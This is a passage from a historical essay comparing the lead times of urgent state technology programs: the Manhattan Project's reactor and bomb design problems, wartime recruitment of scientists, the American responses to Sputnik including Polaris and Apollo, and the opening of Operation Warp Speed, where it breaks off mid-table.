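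The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as fission products decay. It absorbs neutrons so readily that, as it built up, too few were left to keep the reaction going. Once the pile had stopped, the xenon decayed faster than it formed. Half of it decays in about nine hours, so the pile could restart by itself and then fail again. Fermi's first pile had run at far too low a power for the problem to appear.

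The pile needed more uranium to produce enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. DuPont's engineers had built many extra tubes into the pile as a margin of safety, over the objections of some scientists who thought this too cautious. The operators could therefore add uranium to the existing pile and raise its power.

Operators removed the first batch of irradiated uranium on 25 December 1944, almost three months after the shutdown, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945. Xenon caused only part of this delay. Even without it, the uranium would have needed time in the pile and then several weeks in storage while its radioactivity fell.

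Without the spare tubes, a larger replacement pile might not have produced plutonium until after the war, since the first had taken seven months to build. DuPont would also have had to redesign the two other piles already on the way. The extra tubes were an expensive precaution against a fault nobody had predicted, and they helped only because DuPont had paid for them in advance.

### The plutonium gun and the turn to implosion

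Los Alamos initially planned to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium. A cannon inside the bomb would fire one piece of the material into another, and together they would exceed the critical mass. The pieces had to meet quickly, because a stray neutron could start the reaction too early and melt the material before it came together. Plutonium needed a faster gun than uranium, and the designers planned for a speed of about 3,000 feet per second.

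The laboratory received two plutonium guns in March 1944, and they worked well in field tests, but the plutonium proved unsuitable. When plutonium stays in a reactor, some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which releases neutrons without any outside trigger. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned about this. In the spring of 1944, Los Alamos began receiving plutonium from the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge, and measurements confirmed the problem. On 17 July the laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun.

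Hanford was then close to starting up, and the gun was the only well-developed way to use the plutonium it would make. The alternative was implosion, in which ordinary explosives surround a ball of plutonium and crush it inward. This pushes the atoms closer together, so neutrons are more likely to hit another nucleus before they escape. Implosion compresses the ball much faster than a gun can bring two pieces together, but the shock wave has to press evenly from every side, or the ball deforms instead of compressing.

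Seth Neddermeyer had begun testing implosion at Los Alamos in 1943, with little support from the head of weapons engineering, who preferred the familiar gun. His early implosions were too slow and uneven. Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a faster implosion would be more even and need less plutonium. Oppenheimer assigned George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert, to improve the method. When the gun failed, the laboratory had a small implosion program to expand, although success still looked unlikely.

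The Manhattan Project abandoned the gun design for the plutonium bomb in July 1944. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganized the Los Alamos laboratory to focus on implosion, creating one division for the bomb and another for its explosives. That autumn, Conant moved scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos and hired as many civilian machinists as he could find. The project approved an implosion design in March 1945, eight months after abandoning the gun design, and carried out the Trinity test on 16 July, four months later.

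The project skipped most pilot plants to save time, but it kept the experimental pile at Oak Ridge, which probably saved more than six months. Los Alamos did not receive Hanford plutonium until February 1945. If it had discovered the problem only then and still needed a year to solve it, the test would have come in early 1946.

Changing the design delayed the plutonium bomb by much less than a year. Plutonium began arriving in quantity only in May 1945, so a working gun design could not have produced a bomb much earlier. A shortage of enriched uranium seems to have delayed the uranium bomb too. Los Alamos settled that bomb's design in February 1945 and did not think it needed a full test, but the bomb was not ready for use until the summer. By the end, the output of Oak Ridge and Hanford probably limited both weapons.

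Forecasts of when the bomb would be ready became more accurate as the plants took shape. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944. That December he moved the date to the first half of 1945. In August 1944 Groves told General Marshall that the uranium bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945, and the Army used it five days later than that. Groves also hoped to have small implosion weapons by the end of June 1945 if the experiments went well. The Trinity test of an implosion device took place 16 days after the end of June.

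## Recruiting scientists and engineers in the Second World War

The American radar, fuze and bomb programs drew on the same small group of physicists, and training more would take years. To grow quickly, a laboratory had to find specialists who already had jobs and get them released. Its recruiters could ask people they knew or search the registers of scientists and engineers that the American and British governments compiled for the war.

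### Recruiting through acquaintances

The eight members of the NDRC began recruiting in July 1940. They relied largely on their personal networks, according to Gross and Sampat. The Radiation Laboratory recruited the same way that autumn, at an annual conference on applied nuclear physics hosted by MIT. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, attendees noticed an unusual emphasis on microwaves and many private meetings. By the end of the conference, the organizers had signed up the core staff, in time for the laboratory to open in November.

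Recruiters could move this fast partly because the field was small. The laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, and his deputy, Isidor Rabi, were physicists who could judge candidates without a formal search, and they did not need to advertise secret work. Most of the people they hired had never worked on radar, but nuclear physicists were used to building their own radio-frequency and high-voltage equipment, so much of their practical skill carried over.

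By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, 78 percent of the leading physicists and 52 percent of the leading chemists in the directory *American Men of Science* had taken part in OSRD research. These figures, which Gross and Sampat take from OSRD's administrative history, cover only the most eminent people. They may count a professor who occasionally advised a committee the same as one who had moved to MIT. They also leave out physicists who worked only for the Navy or industry. Even so, few leading physicists can have been free when the United States entered the war.

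Britain's radar program also recruited through personal contact. In the summer of 1939, a new graduate from Manchester was interviewed in London by Robert Watson-Watt, the pioneer of British radar, and C. P. Snow, who advised the government on choosing scientists. The graduate describes the meeting in *Memoirs of a Boffin*. The physiologist A. V. Hill, secretary of the Royal Society, wrote to the universities for the names and specialties of their scientists, past and present. International Churchill Society (2022) reports that the replies produced a list of some 7,000 people.

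### What the registers supplied

The American government set up the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel in July 1940, a year after the National Research Council began planning it. Clerks recorded people's skills on punch cards, which machines could sort. In January 1941 Roosevelt told the Roster's director that he was glad to hear it was working well, in a letter that Swann Galleries later put up for auction. But the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* reports that the Roster was not yet fully running that April, when Vannevar Bush ran short of people to lead his growing number of projects. He paid for a new Office of Scientific Personnel to prepare a more carefully evaluated register.

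The Roster held details of 690,000 people by late 1944, but that figure does not show how many of them it moved into war work. Britain counted both the people on its Central Register and those the register moved into war work. The Central Register grew out of offers of help during the Munich crisis of 1938.

The Central Register had more than 95,000 names by October 1939, according to Hansard (1939). In July 1940 the government made registration compulsory for engineers, chemists, physicists and quantity surveyors. By the end of September the register had 190,338 names and had filled 9,001 posts, or about one for every 21 names, according to Hansard (1940). Staff costs that summer were low, at around £4,000 a month for about 1,000 placings, or £4 per placing (Hansard's *Central Register*).

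Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, told Parliament that the register was an inventory and was never meant to find people jobs. It listed 28,423 scientists in November 1940, and practically all of them were already working. Most placings moved somebody to more important work, so a low number did not mean the other scientists were being wasted. Bevin was defending his own department, but the argument is reasonable. The 9,001 placings are also a poor measure of scientific recruitment because the register covered managers and administrators too, and had far more of them than anyone wanted.

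The supply of scientists ran low even as the register grew, because registration could find overlooked specialists but not train new ones. In May 1941 a member of Parliament suggested that the register was "running very dry" for some kinds of scientist (Hansard's *Retired Scientists and Technicians*). A month later it had nearly 199,000 names, including about 107,000 engineers and 29,000 scientists (Hansard, 1941).

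The register also worked badly at first because its clerks knew little about science. Nobody had asked applicants for their salaries, so the clerks could not tell a manager earning £500 from one earning £5,000. In September 1940 the ministry appointed technical officers who could talk to scientists and employers in their own terms. They visited firms to negotiate the release of particular people and interviewed science and engineering students before they graduated.

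These visits made the register work more like a personal network. Asking acquaintances was probably the faster way to find a project leader, but a register was more useful for finding large numbers of competent junior people whom no professor at MIT had met.

### How fast the laboratories grew

Bush originally wanted most scientists to stay in their own laboratories, because building large central ones would have taken too long and disrupted teaching. By the end of 1941, however, the projects needed so many people from different disciplines that central laboratories were growing at several universities. According to the National Academies, the Radiation Laboratory eventually had scientists and technicians from 69 academic institutions.

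| Group | Early count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | about 20 scientists, November 1940 | 3,500 to 4,000 staff, 1945 |
| Section T (proximity fuze) | under 100 staff, spring 1942 | over 700 staff, about spring 1944 |
| Army technicians at Los Alamos | 475, end of 1943 | about 1,800, 1945 |

On these figures, the Radiation Laboratory's staff doubled about every seven months on average, and the fuze group's every eight or nine. The Radiation Laboratory's rate is somewhat too high, because its early count covers only scientists and its later one covers all staff. The number of American physicists could not have grown that fast, so most of the new staff must have been engineers, technicians, recent graduates and people from other fields.

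Section T still had fewer than 100 people in the spring of 1942, after the fuze had passed its firing test, and grew mainly during the fuze's final development. A laboratory of this kind may therefore need a few exceptional people quickly and several hundred competent ones a year or two later, which gives its recruiters some time to find the larger group.

### The draft and the Special Engineer Detachment

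Many competent scientists and engineers were young men whom the Army also wanted. According to the National Academies history, the American draft at first tended to take them indiscriminately. OSRD applied for deferments, which postponed call-up for men doing essential work. Its relations with the draft authorities later improved.

Deferments were awkward in a democracy at war because they looked like a privilege for the educated. Bush accepted that nobody should have special treatment. But in his 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (republished by NSF, 2023), he concluded that too many trained scientists and engineers had gone into uniform and that the services had not always made full use of them.

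According to the Department of Energy's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, by May 1943 junior scientists were almost the only scientifically educated people still available, and many were liable to the draft. The Manhattan Project therefore left drafted men in the Army and gave them technical work in its Special Engineer Detachment, which General Somervell created that month.

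To find recruits, the Army searched the National Roster and asked colleges for the names of graduates who had been drafted. It also took men from its own training courses. In one example from the Nuclear Museum, nine of the 30 mechanical engineers who finished a course at the University of Maryland went to the Manhattan Project.

The first members of the Special Engineer Detachment reached Los Alamos in October 1943, five months after the detachment was created. doc.surf's *Special Engineer Detachment* counts 475 there by the end of the year. By 1945 the detachment had more than 3,000 soldiers across the project, including 1,800 at Los Alamos. *Scientists in uniform*, an article on the laboratory's history, says that 42 percent of the laboratory's people wore uniforms. A conference abstract, *SED Alumni*, reports no more than a few hundred detachment members at Los Alamos, which is hard to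 reconcile with the other figures.

Many of the soldiers worked as machinists, mechanics or electronics technicians, and some worked directly with the scientists. One of them, Val Fitch, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1980, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Sailor in the Los Alamos Navy*. The detachment recovered people quickly, but the Army spent months looking for specialists it had drafted itself. Earlier deferments would have avoided some of that searching.

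### Competition between radar and the bomb

OSRD ranked its projects when it allocated leading scientists, but radar, fission and penicillin were all near the top, so the ranking could not settle disputes among them. When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, the Radiation Laboratory, which worked on radar, had been recruiting physicists for more than two years.

According to the National Academies history, radar became Bush's most urgent project that spring because of the air war over Britain, and he had to divert physicists and engineers whom Los Alamos badly needed. That explanation is doubtful, since the heaviest bombing of Britain had ended in May 1941, but the radar laboratory and Los Alamos certainly wanted the same people.

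Some physicists moved from radar to the atomic bomb project. Robert Bacher, a member of the Radiation Laboratory's steering committee, left to run experimental physics at Los Alamos, where he and other scientists refused to join the Army. Luis Alvarez, another committee member, went there later. Moving a senior physicist was much faster than training one, but it left a gap in his old laboratory. Bacher's departure probably disrupted radar work less in 1943 than it would have in 1941, because several early radar designs had already gone to manufacturers.

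In August 1941 Britain set up a committee under Lord Hankey, a senior minister, to decide which competing demands for technical staff came first. The armed forces and supply departments reported their needs to it every quarter, with forecasts for the next 18 months, so the committee could plan for shortages as well as divide up the people available.

### Security rules and refugees

Scientists also needed a security clearance, a government check on whether they could be trusted with secret work. This was a particular obstacle for refugees from Germany, Austria, Hungary and Italy. Brinson's *Imperial College and the Refugees from Nazism* cites a 1939 British register of about 2,200 displaced academics, including 1,370 from Germany and 463 from Austria. They came from all fields, so only some could have helped with weapons research.

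Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee at the University of Birmingham, was barred from the secret radar work that occupied many of the physicists there. He instead worked with Rudolf Peierls on the calculations that led to the MAUD report. Officials had not planned this. They had restricted radar work because it seemed more urgent, while uranium research was still open to refugees.

The United States was also inconsistent in its treatment of refugee scientists. The Hungarian émigrés Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller advised the government's first uranium committee. In 1940 Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, but refugees continued the research at universities, and Wigner later led much of the design work for the Hanford piles.

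Officials could also make exceptions to the clearance rules for someone the project could not replace. In July 1943 Groves ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer over the objections of Army security officers, months after Oppenheimer began running Los Alamos.

Even scientists with clearances had limited access to information. Bush wrote that wartime research groups knew relatively little about what other groups were doing. OSRD enforced this separation although everyone involved understood that it prevented the exchange of ideas that good research depends on, and nobody measured how much it delayed the work.

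### Why new specialists took years

An experienced physicist could start on radar within weeks of agreeing to move, but training a new researcher took at least six years after high school. Bush calculated that someone leaving high school in 1945 would not be ready for effective research until 1951. The American wartime laboratories therefore depended almost entirely on people who had begun their training before the war.

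Britain tried to train more scientists and engineers during the war. In the autumn of 1939, an adviser to the Central Register warned the Ministry of Labour of a coming shortage of radio and telephone engineers. The ministry took no special action, because the armed forces' estimates showed no need for it. The expansion of radar made the shortage acute in the summer of 1940.

In June 1941 the government announced state bursaries, which paid the tuition and living costs of students in radio, engineering and chemistry. It awarded about 2,000 for courses starting that October. Officials had hoped to put some of the radio students to work after a year, but many at Cambridge could not reach an adequate standard in less than three years. The government eventually set a limit of two years and three months for technical students in England and Wales, so the first group had to finish by about January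 1944, some three and a half years after the shortage became acute.

Universities could help sooner by steering existing physics and mathematics students into radio courses. Technical colleges also ran an intensive course for people who already had a basic engineering certificate. It lasted six months full-time instead of the usual two years part-time, and about 4,200 people took it in the four years from January 1942.

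| Starting point | Time before useful technical or research work |
|---|---|
| Experienced physicist in another job | weeks |
| Engineer with a basic certificate | 6 months |
| New science or engineering student | up to 27 months |
| High-school leaver who wants to do research | at least 6 years |

More bursaries in 1941 would have increased the number of graduates in January 1944, but the students would not have graduated any sooner. Acting on the 1939 warning could have produced graduates earlier. If the first students had started in October 1940, they would have finished by early 1943.

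### The cost to universities

The United States interrupted scientific training much more than Britain did. From 1940, few American students over 18 completed a normal science course, apart from men unfit for service and some students in military medical and engineering programs. The armed forces took all physically fit graduate students except those in war research. Universities also lost teachers to the war laboratories.

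Bush's report, in the NSF edition, estimates that the country lost about 150,000 bachelor's degrees in science and technology because of the war, and predicts a shortage of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees by 1955. The draft probably caused most of the loss in bachelor's degrees, since the laboratories had little use for students who had barely started. Bush was arguing for federal scholarships, so he had a reason to stress the loss. Some of the missing students enrolled after the war as veterans, so part of the deficit was temporary.

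Degree counts also leave out what people learned in the laboratories. *SED Alumni* describes the Los Alamos detachment as a training ground for future physicists, chemists and engineers, because its members worked closely with established scientists. Gross and Sampat think that OSRD also trained a generation of researchers and research managers. This gain is real but hard to compare with the lost degrees, especially since the people who stayed in fighting units received none of this training.

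The diversion of scientists from basic research is even harder to measure. Vannevar Bush wrote that American science had been "living on our fat" for more than five years, using existing knowledge while adding less to it.

Vannevar Bush's scientific-personnel committee proposed 24,000 undergraduate scholarships and 900 graduate fellowships, at about $30 million a year once the program was fully running. Recipients would join a National Science Reserve, which the government could call on for scientific work in an emergency. The program would have given the government a supply of trained people and a list of their names for the next mobilization, but the government did not start a large program for science education until after Sputnik.

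## From Sputnik to Apollo

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit. A much larger Sputnik followed on 3 November with a dog on board. Many Americans had assumed that their country was ahead, and a rocket that could launch a satellite could probably also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The American government's responses took between four months and twelve years to produce results. The table includes the Moon landing among these results, although it is less closely linked to Sputnik than the others are.

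| Response | Result | Time from Sputnik | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1 | Satellite in orbit, 31 January 1958 | under 4 months | Army satellite plan of 1954 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | Agency created, February 1958 | 4 months | none of its own |
| National Defense Education Act | Law signed, 2 September 1958 | 11 months | long debate about school reform |
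| NASA | Agency opened, 1 October 1958 | 12 months | existing aeronautics agency |
| Polaris | Submarine on patrol, 15 November 1960 | 37 months | program approved in December 1956 |
| Apollo | Moon landing, 20 July 1969 | 141 months | F-1 engine, begun in 1955 |

The government created the agencies and passed the education act quickly because these steps took only a decision and some money. NASA also took over the staff and laboratories of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had about 8,000 employees. Opening either agency did not in itself produce a usable output such as a satellite or a missile.

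### Explorer 1

Neil McElroy, soon to be secretary of defense, was visiting the Army's rocket center in Huntsville, Alabama, on the evening of the Sputnik launch. Wernher von Braun, the center's chief engineer, told him the Army could launch a satellite in 60 days. NASA's *Story of Explorer 1* reports that General John Medaris, von Braun's commander, told von Braun to make it 90. The Army received its order on 8 November and launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 84 days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Blast from the past* (2018) gives 87 days, perhaps because it uses an earlier date for the order.

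In its history of the project, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the satellite, treats the 90-day story as a legend. In 1954 von Braun's group proposed launching a satellite in September 1956 at the earliest. The Defense Department chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket in 1955 and forbade the Army to launch satellites. But the Army still needed to test heat shields for warheads, and in September 1956 it flew a rocket nearly identical to its proposed satellite launcher, with sand instead of fuel in the fourth stage, to 1,098 kilometers. The 1954 forecast therefore looks about right, and most of the later delay came from the government's choice of Vanguard.

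Medaris kept two of the rockets in storage so that his staff could prepare them quickly. He also stored upper stages under the pretext of testing how long they would last. After Sputnik, he told von Braun to take the rockets out, although no one in Washington had yet approved a launch.

The satellite was newer than the rocket, but the laboratory had assembled and tested it by 11 January, about two months after the order. It also had a head start, because James Van Allen of the University of Iowa had designed his radiation detector to fit either the Navy's satellite or the Army's. The engineers saved more time by leaving out the tape recorder he wanted, which would have stored data while the satellite was out of range of ground stations.

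The Navy's Vanguard program had planned its first full satellite launch for the spring of 1958, with only rocket tests before then. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower announced a launch by the end of 1957, and the Navy put a small satellite on one of the test rockets. On 6 December the rocket rose a few feet, fell back and exploded. Vanguard reached orbit on 17 March 1958, roughly on its original schedule. The Army's crash program thus brought the first American satellite forward by only about six weeks. However, nobody could have counted on Vanguard in November 1957, and two more of its launches failed in the first four months of 1958.

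### Polaris before and after Sputnik

Polaris was a nuclear missile that a submarine could fire from underwater. In November 1955 the Navy created a Special Projects Office under Admiral William Raborn to adapt the Army's Jupiter missile for use at sea. Jupiter burned liquid fuel, which was dangerous to store on a ship. A solid-fuel version would have weighed about 160,000 pounds, and a large submarine could have carried only four.

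Two advances in 1956 made a smaller missile possible. Researchers found that adding large amounts of powdered aluminum gave solid fuel more thrust per pound. That summer, at a Navy-sponsored study, the physicist Edward Teller predicted that much lighter warheads would be ready by the time the Navy needed them. According to FAS's *SLBM*, these advances reduced the planned missile's weight to about 30,000 pounds. The secretary of defense approved Polaris on 8 December 1956, ten months before Sputnik, and the Navy gave it the highest priority that month.

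Watson, in *The Strategic Missile Submarine Force and APL's Role in Its Development*, gives the original and revised schedules. Ranges are in nautical miles.

| Milestone | Plan of early 1957 | Plan approved in December 1957 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missile | 1,500-mile range, ready for testing by January 1963 | 1,200-mile range, ready by December 1959 | first submerged launch in July 1960, with a range of about 1,000 miles |
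| First submarines in service | 1965 | early 1962 | November 1960 |
| 1,500-mile missile | 1965 | mid-1963 | 1962 |

The Defense Department soon shortened the schedule again. *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, a report on progress in December 1957, gave October 1960 as the expected completion date for the first submarine and its missiles. The *George Washington* left on patrol with 16 missiles on 15 November 1960, 47 months after the program was approved and 35 months after its first acceleration was approved.

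The Navy gained much of this time by accepting a shorter range for the first missile, the A-1, which meant that submarines had to patrol closer to their targets. George Kistiakowsky, who had worked on the plutonium bomb's explosives at Los Alamos, told the president's science adviser that 1960 was a realistic date for a missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. He also warned of possible navigation and guidance problems (*Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*).

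The Navy also did not wait for a new submarine. Shipyards took attack submarines already under construction, cut them in half, and inserted a section with 16 missile tubes. The *George Washington* began as the attack submarine *Scorpion*. Watson adds that the schedule left little opportunity to test the subsystems separately before installing them.

To pay for the faster program, the Navy cancelled a jet seaplane and two other missiles. When the first patrol began, the Navy had not yet shown in tests that the entire weapon worked. The submarine *Ethan Allen* carried out a complete test, including a nuclear explosion, only in May 1962, 18 months later. That test came about six months after a moratorium on nuclear testing ended, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*.

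Accounts of Polaris disagree about how much time Sputnik saved. Livermore, which designed the warhead, says the missile was five years early. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* says three years. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the A-1 with different dates in the original plan. The fairest comparison uses the A-2, which had the 1,500-mile range the Navy first asked for. It entered service in 1962 instead of 1965, about three years early.

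Even three years may overstate Sputnik's effect, because the original dates may have been cautious. In *Success and successors*, Spinardi (1994) argues that the Special Projects Office managed expectations of Polaris as skilfully as it managed the technology. He adds that the Navy was also in a hurry because it wanted to establish its right to ballistic missiles before the Air Force took over the field. Still, the Navy was sensible to accept a weaker first missile, since it could replace it without replacing the submarine. By October 1965 it had withdrawn the last A-1s and was refitting their submarines for a longer-range version.

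### Which date started Apollo?

The summer of 1961 is the best date for the funded start of the Moon landing program, because Congress voted the first large increase in NASA's budget then. Sputnik is a poor starting date because no president ordered a landing for more than three years afterwards, and Eisenhower declined to commit to one. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and on 25 May President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

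| Starting point | Date | Time to the landing in July 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force begins work on the F-1 engine | 1955 | about 14 years |
| Sputnik | October 1957 | 11 years 9 months |
| NASA opens | October 1958 | 10 years 9 months |
| NASA signs the F-1 contract | January 1959 | 10 years 6 months |
| Kennedy's speech | May 1961 | 8 years 2 months |
| NASA announces how it will land | July 1962 | 7 years |

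Five F-1 engines, each producing about 1.5 million pounds of thrust, powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. *The F-1 Rocket Engine* (Weber, 2024) traces the engine to an Air Force program of 1955, when the United States had no approved rocket that needed anything so powerful. NASA inherited the project and signed a development contract with the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, on 9 January 1959. Von Braun's team had been studying large rockets since 1956, and ARPA authorized the first Saturn rocket in 1958, according to a NASA history.

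These early starts probably made Kennedy's deadline achievable. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967, 106 months after the F-1 contract. If NASA had signed that contract on the day of Kennedy's speech and taken just as long, the first flight would have come in March 1970, after the deadline. This calculation probably overstates how long a crash program would have taken, since NASA had much less money before 1961 and the 106 months include time spent waiting for the rest of the rocket. But NASA would have had to save well over a year on the engine to leave time for test flights and a landing.

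A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts and also delayed Apollo's first crewed flight from February 1967 to October 1968. Work on the Saturn V and uncrewed flights continued, so the landing slipped by less and came five months before the end of the decade.

### Choosing how to land

When Kennedy spoke, NASA had not decided how to reach the Moon. It considered three methods.

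- In direct ascent, one enormous rocket called Nova would send a large spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface and back.
- In Earth-orbit rendezvous, smaller rockets would launch the spacecraft in parts, and astronauts would assemble or refuel it near the Earth.
- In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took astronauts down and brought them back to it.

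The advantage of the small lander follows from the rocket equation:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Landing from lunar orbit requires a change in speed of about 2 kilometers per second, and returning to orbit requires about the same. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometers per second, the ratio of starting mass to final mass is e^(4/3), or about 3.8. Each tonne that lands and returns therefore requires 2.8 tonnes of fuel in lunar orbit, not counting the extra engines and tanks, and a rocket has to lift all that fuel from Earth. By leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home in lunar orbit, NASA could fit the whole mission on one Saturn V.

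John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, had been promoting this method since late 1960. Alessi's *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?* describes the two-volume report that Houbolt's committee issued on 31 October 1961, which stressed the savings in weight. Many at NASA thought the method too dangerous, because astronauts who failed to meet the main spacecraft would be stranded a quarter of a million miles from Earth.

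By early 1962, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, von Braun and others had made it clear that Nova was too ambitious to expect within the decade. Both kinds of rendezvous still looked feasible. NASA's managers ordered more comparisons, partly to get the Huntsville and Houston centers to agree. The agency's leaders accepted lunar-orbit rendezvous at the end of June and announced it on 11 July 1962, more than 13 months after Kennedy's speech. The president's science advisers kept questioning the choice until NASA awarded the contract for the lander in November.

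The 13 months were about a seventh of the time between the speech and the landing. In that time, NASA chose a builder for the main spacecraft in November 1961 and approved the Saturn V early in 1962. But no company could design the lander until NASA had decided whether there would be one, and the lander became one of the last parts to be ready. It first flew, without a crew, in January 1968. When astronauts first orbited the Moon that December, they went without it because it was still behind schedule.

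An earlier choice of lunar-orbit rendezvous would therefore have given the lander more time. But in mid-1961 many of NASA's engineers still favored direct ascent, and a quick decision could easily have committed the program to Nova. The comparison took a year, much less than the several years the program would have spent on Nova, which would have missed the deadline.

### Money and people

Federal budget records give NASA's total spending for each fiscal year, which then ran from July to June. The totals include satellites and other work, but Apollo accounted for more than half of the spending in the peak years.

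| Fiscal year | NASA spending |
|---|---|
| 1960 | $0.4 billion |
| 1961 | $0.7 billion |
| 1962 | $1.3 billion |
| 1963 | $2.6 billion |
| 1964 | $4.2 billion |
| 1965 | $5.1 billion |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion |
| 1967 | $5.4 billion |
| 1968 | $4.7 billion |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion |

NASA's spending roughly doubled in each of the two years after fiscal 1961 and peaked in fiscal 1966, at 4.4 percent of the federal budget and about 0.75 percent of national output. This was about five years after Kennedy's speech and more than three years before the Moon landing. As in the Manhattan Project, the heaviest spending was on plants and equipment and came before most of the testing and operation.

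Employment followed a similar course. NASA's contractors employed about 36,500 people on its projects in 1960 and about 377,000 in 1965. The agency's own staff grew from about 10,000 to 34,000 in those years and peaked at about 36,000 in 1966. The combined workforce was largest in 1965, at about 411,000, and had fallen by roughly half by 1969, the year of the landing. Like the budget figures, these cover all of NASA's work.

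NASA's official cost for Apollo was $25.4 billion. Dreier (2020), in *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo*, objects that a single total hides how NASA divided the money and when it was spent. He used the original budget documents for his analysis. Based on his work, The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the whole lunar effort at $28 billion, including the Gemini flights that prepared for Apollo and the robotic missions to the Moon.

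Conversions into modern money are less certain. The Planetary Society (2019) estimated the lunar effort at $288 billion in 2019 dollars, while its cost page lists $338 billion, labeled as 2020 dollars. One year's inflation cannot explain that gap, so the original $28 billion is the safer figure.

### The education act and the supply of scientists

The National Defense Education Act was the large science education program that the government had not adopted in 1945. Its funding included money for student loans, school equipment, language teaching and graduate fellowships. Congress could pass it within a year of Sputnik partly because school reform had been under discussion for most of a decade (*The impact of Sputnik on education*, Physics Today, 2007).

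The act provided 1,000 graduate fellowships in its first year and 1,500 in each of the next three, in the humanities as well as the sciences. Each lasted up to three years. The first fellows began in autumn 1959, so few can have finished a doctorate before 1962, almost five years after Sputnik. Undergraduates who started college with one of the act's loans would have needed until the middle or late 1960s to finish one.

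American universities awarded about 8,800 doctorates in all fields in 1958, 11,500 in 1962, 16,300 in 1965 and 29,500 in 1970. The growth up to 1962 came mostly from students who had begun their studies before the act could help them. The faster growth after that fits the timing of the fellowships, but 1,500 fellowships a year could account for less than a third of the increase between 1962 and 1965, even if every holder finished and none would have done so otherwise. Congress later expanded the program, but growing college enrollment also created more academic jobs, and until 1968 graduate students could postpone the draft.

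Economists have not settled how much of the growth to credit to the fellowships. Brookings' *Investing in the best and brightest* credits higher research spending as well as fellowships from both the act and the National Science Foundation. That is more plausible than crediting the act alone, because research spending created the jobs that made a doctorate worth having. Ehrenberg (1992), in *The Flow of New Doctorates*, was more skeptical about such policies in general and found that people who recommended more student aid had little evidence of how many extra doctorates it would produce.

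The act came too late to train most of the people who built Apollo. NASA's workforce peaked in 1965, when the first fellows had been out of graduate school for at most about three years. Like the wartime laboratories, Apollo relied mainly on scientists and engineers who had begun their training before the emergency.

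## Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was the American government's program to speed up the development and manufacture of Covid-19 vaccines. The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services announced it on 15 May 2020. Seven months later, on 14 December, the first Americans outside a clinical trial received a vaccine. Bown and Bollyky (2021) report in *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* that before the pandemic, no new vaccine had got through clinical development in less than four years.

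### Targets and deliveries

China shared the virus's genetic sequence in early January 2020. By 24 February Moderna, an American biotechnology start-up, was shipping a candidate vaccine for its first human trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

| Result | Date | Time from the sequence | Time from the launch |
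|---|---|---|---|
| First authorization | December 2020 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100 million American doses | February 2021 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 300 million American doses | late April or May 2021 | 15 to 16 months | 11 to 12 months |

The date for 100 million doses comes from *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown 2022), which uses a data company's estimates of deliveries. The date for 300 million is less certain. Manufacturers were releasing about 24 million doses a week in March 2021, and at that rate they would have passed 300 million around 20 April, but Bown's delivery figures suggest May.

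The program's stated goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January, 21 percent of the goal. The first doses were early, but the goal set no date for the last dose, so whether the program was late depends on how one reads the goal.

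Pfizer and Moderna had a firmer deadline, since their contracts called for 200 million doses by 31 March. By the end of January, 46 percent of the time between the first authorization and that deadline had passed, and the companies had released 32 percent of the doses. They then largely caught up. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that 226 million doses had been released by 29 March, including some of Johnson & Johnson's newly authorized vaccine.

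Many of those doses had not yet been given to anyone. By 27 March the government had distributed 180.6 million, and health workers had reported giving 147.8 million. That winter, state and local officials complained that they did not know how many doses to expect or when. A lead time that ends when doses are released therefore leaves out several weeks of shipping and scheduling.

### Six candidates and their contracts

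*Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes Operation Warp Speed as explicitly modeled on the Manhattan Project. The program supported six COVID-19 vaccine candidates based on three technologies. A messenger-RNA vaccine gives human cells temporary instructions for making the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The immune system then learns to recognize the spike. A viral-vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the spike protein itself.

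The values in the table are GAO's figures for each company's first production contract.

| Company | Technology | Production contract | FDA authorization by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | messenger RNA | July 2020, $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
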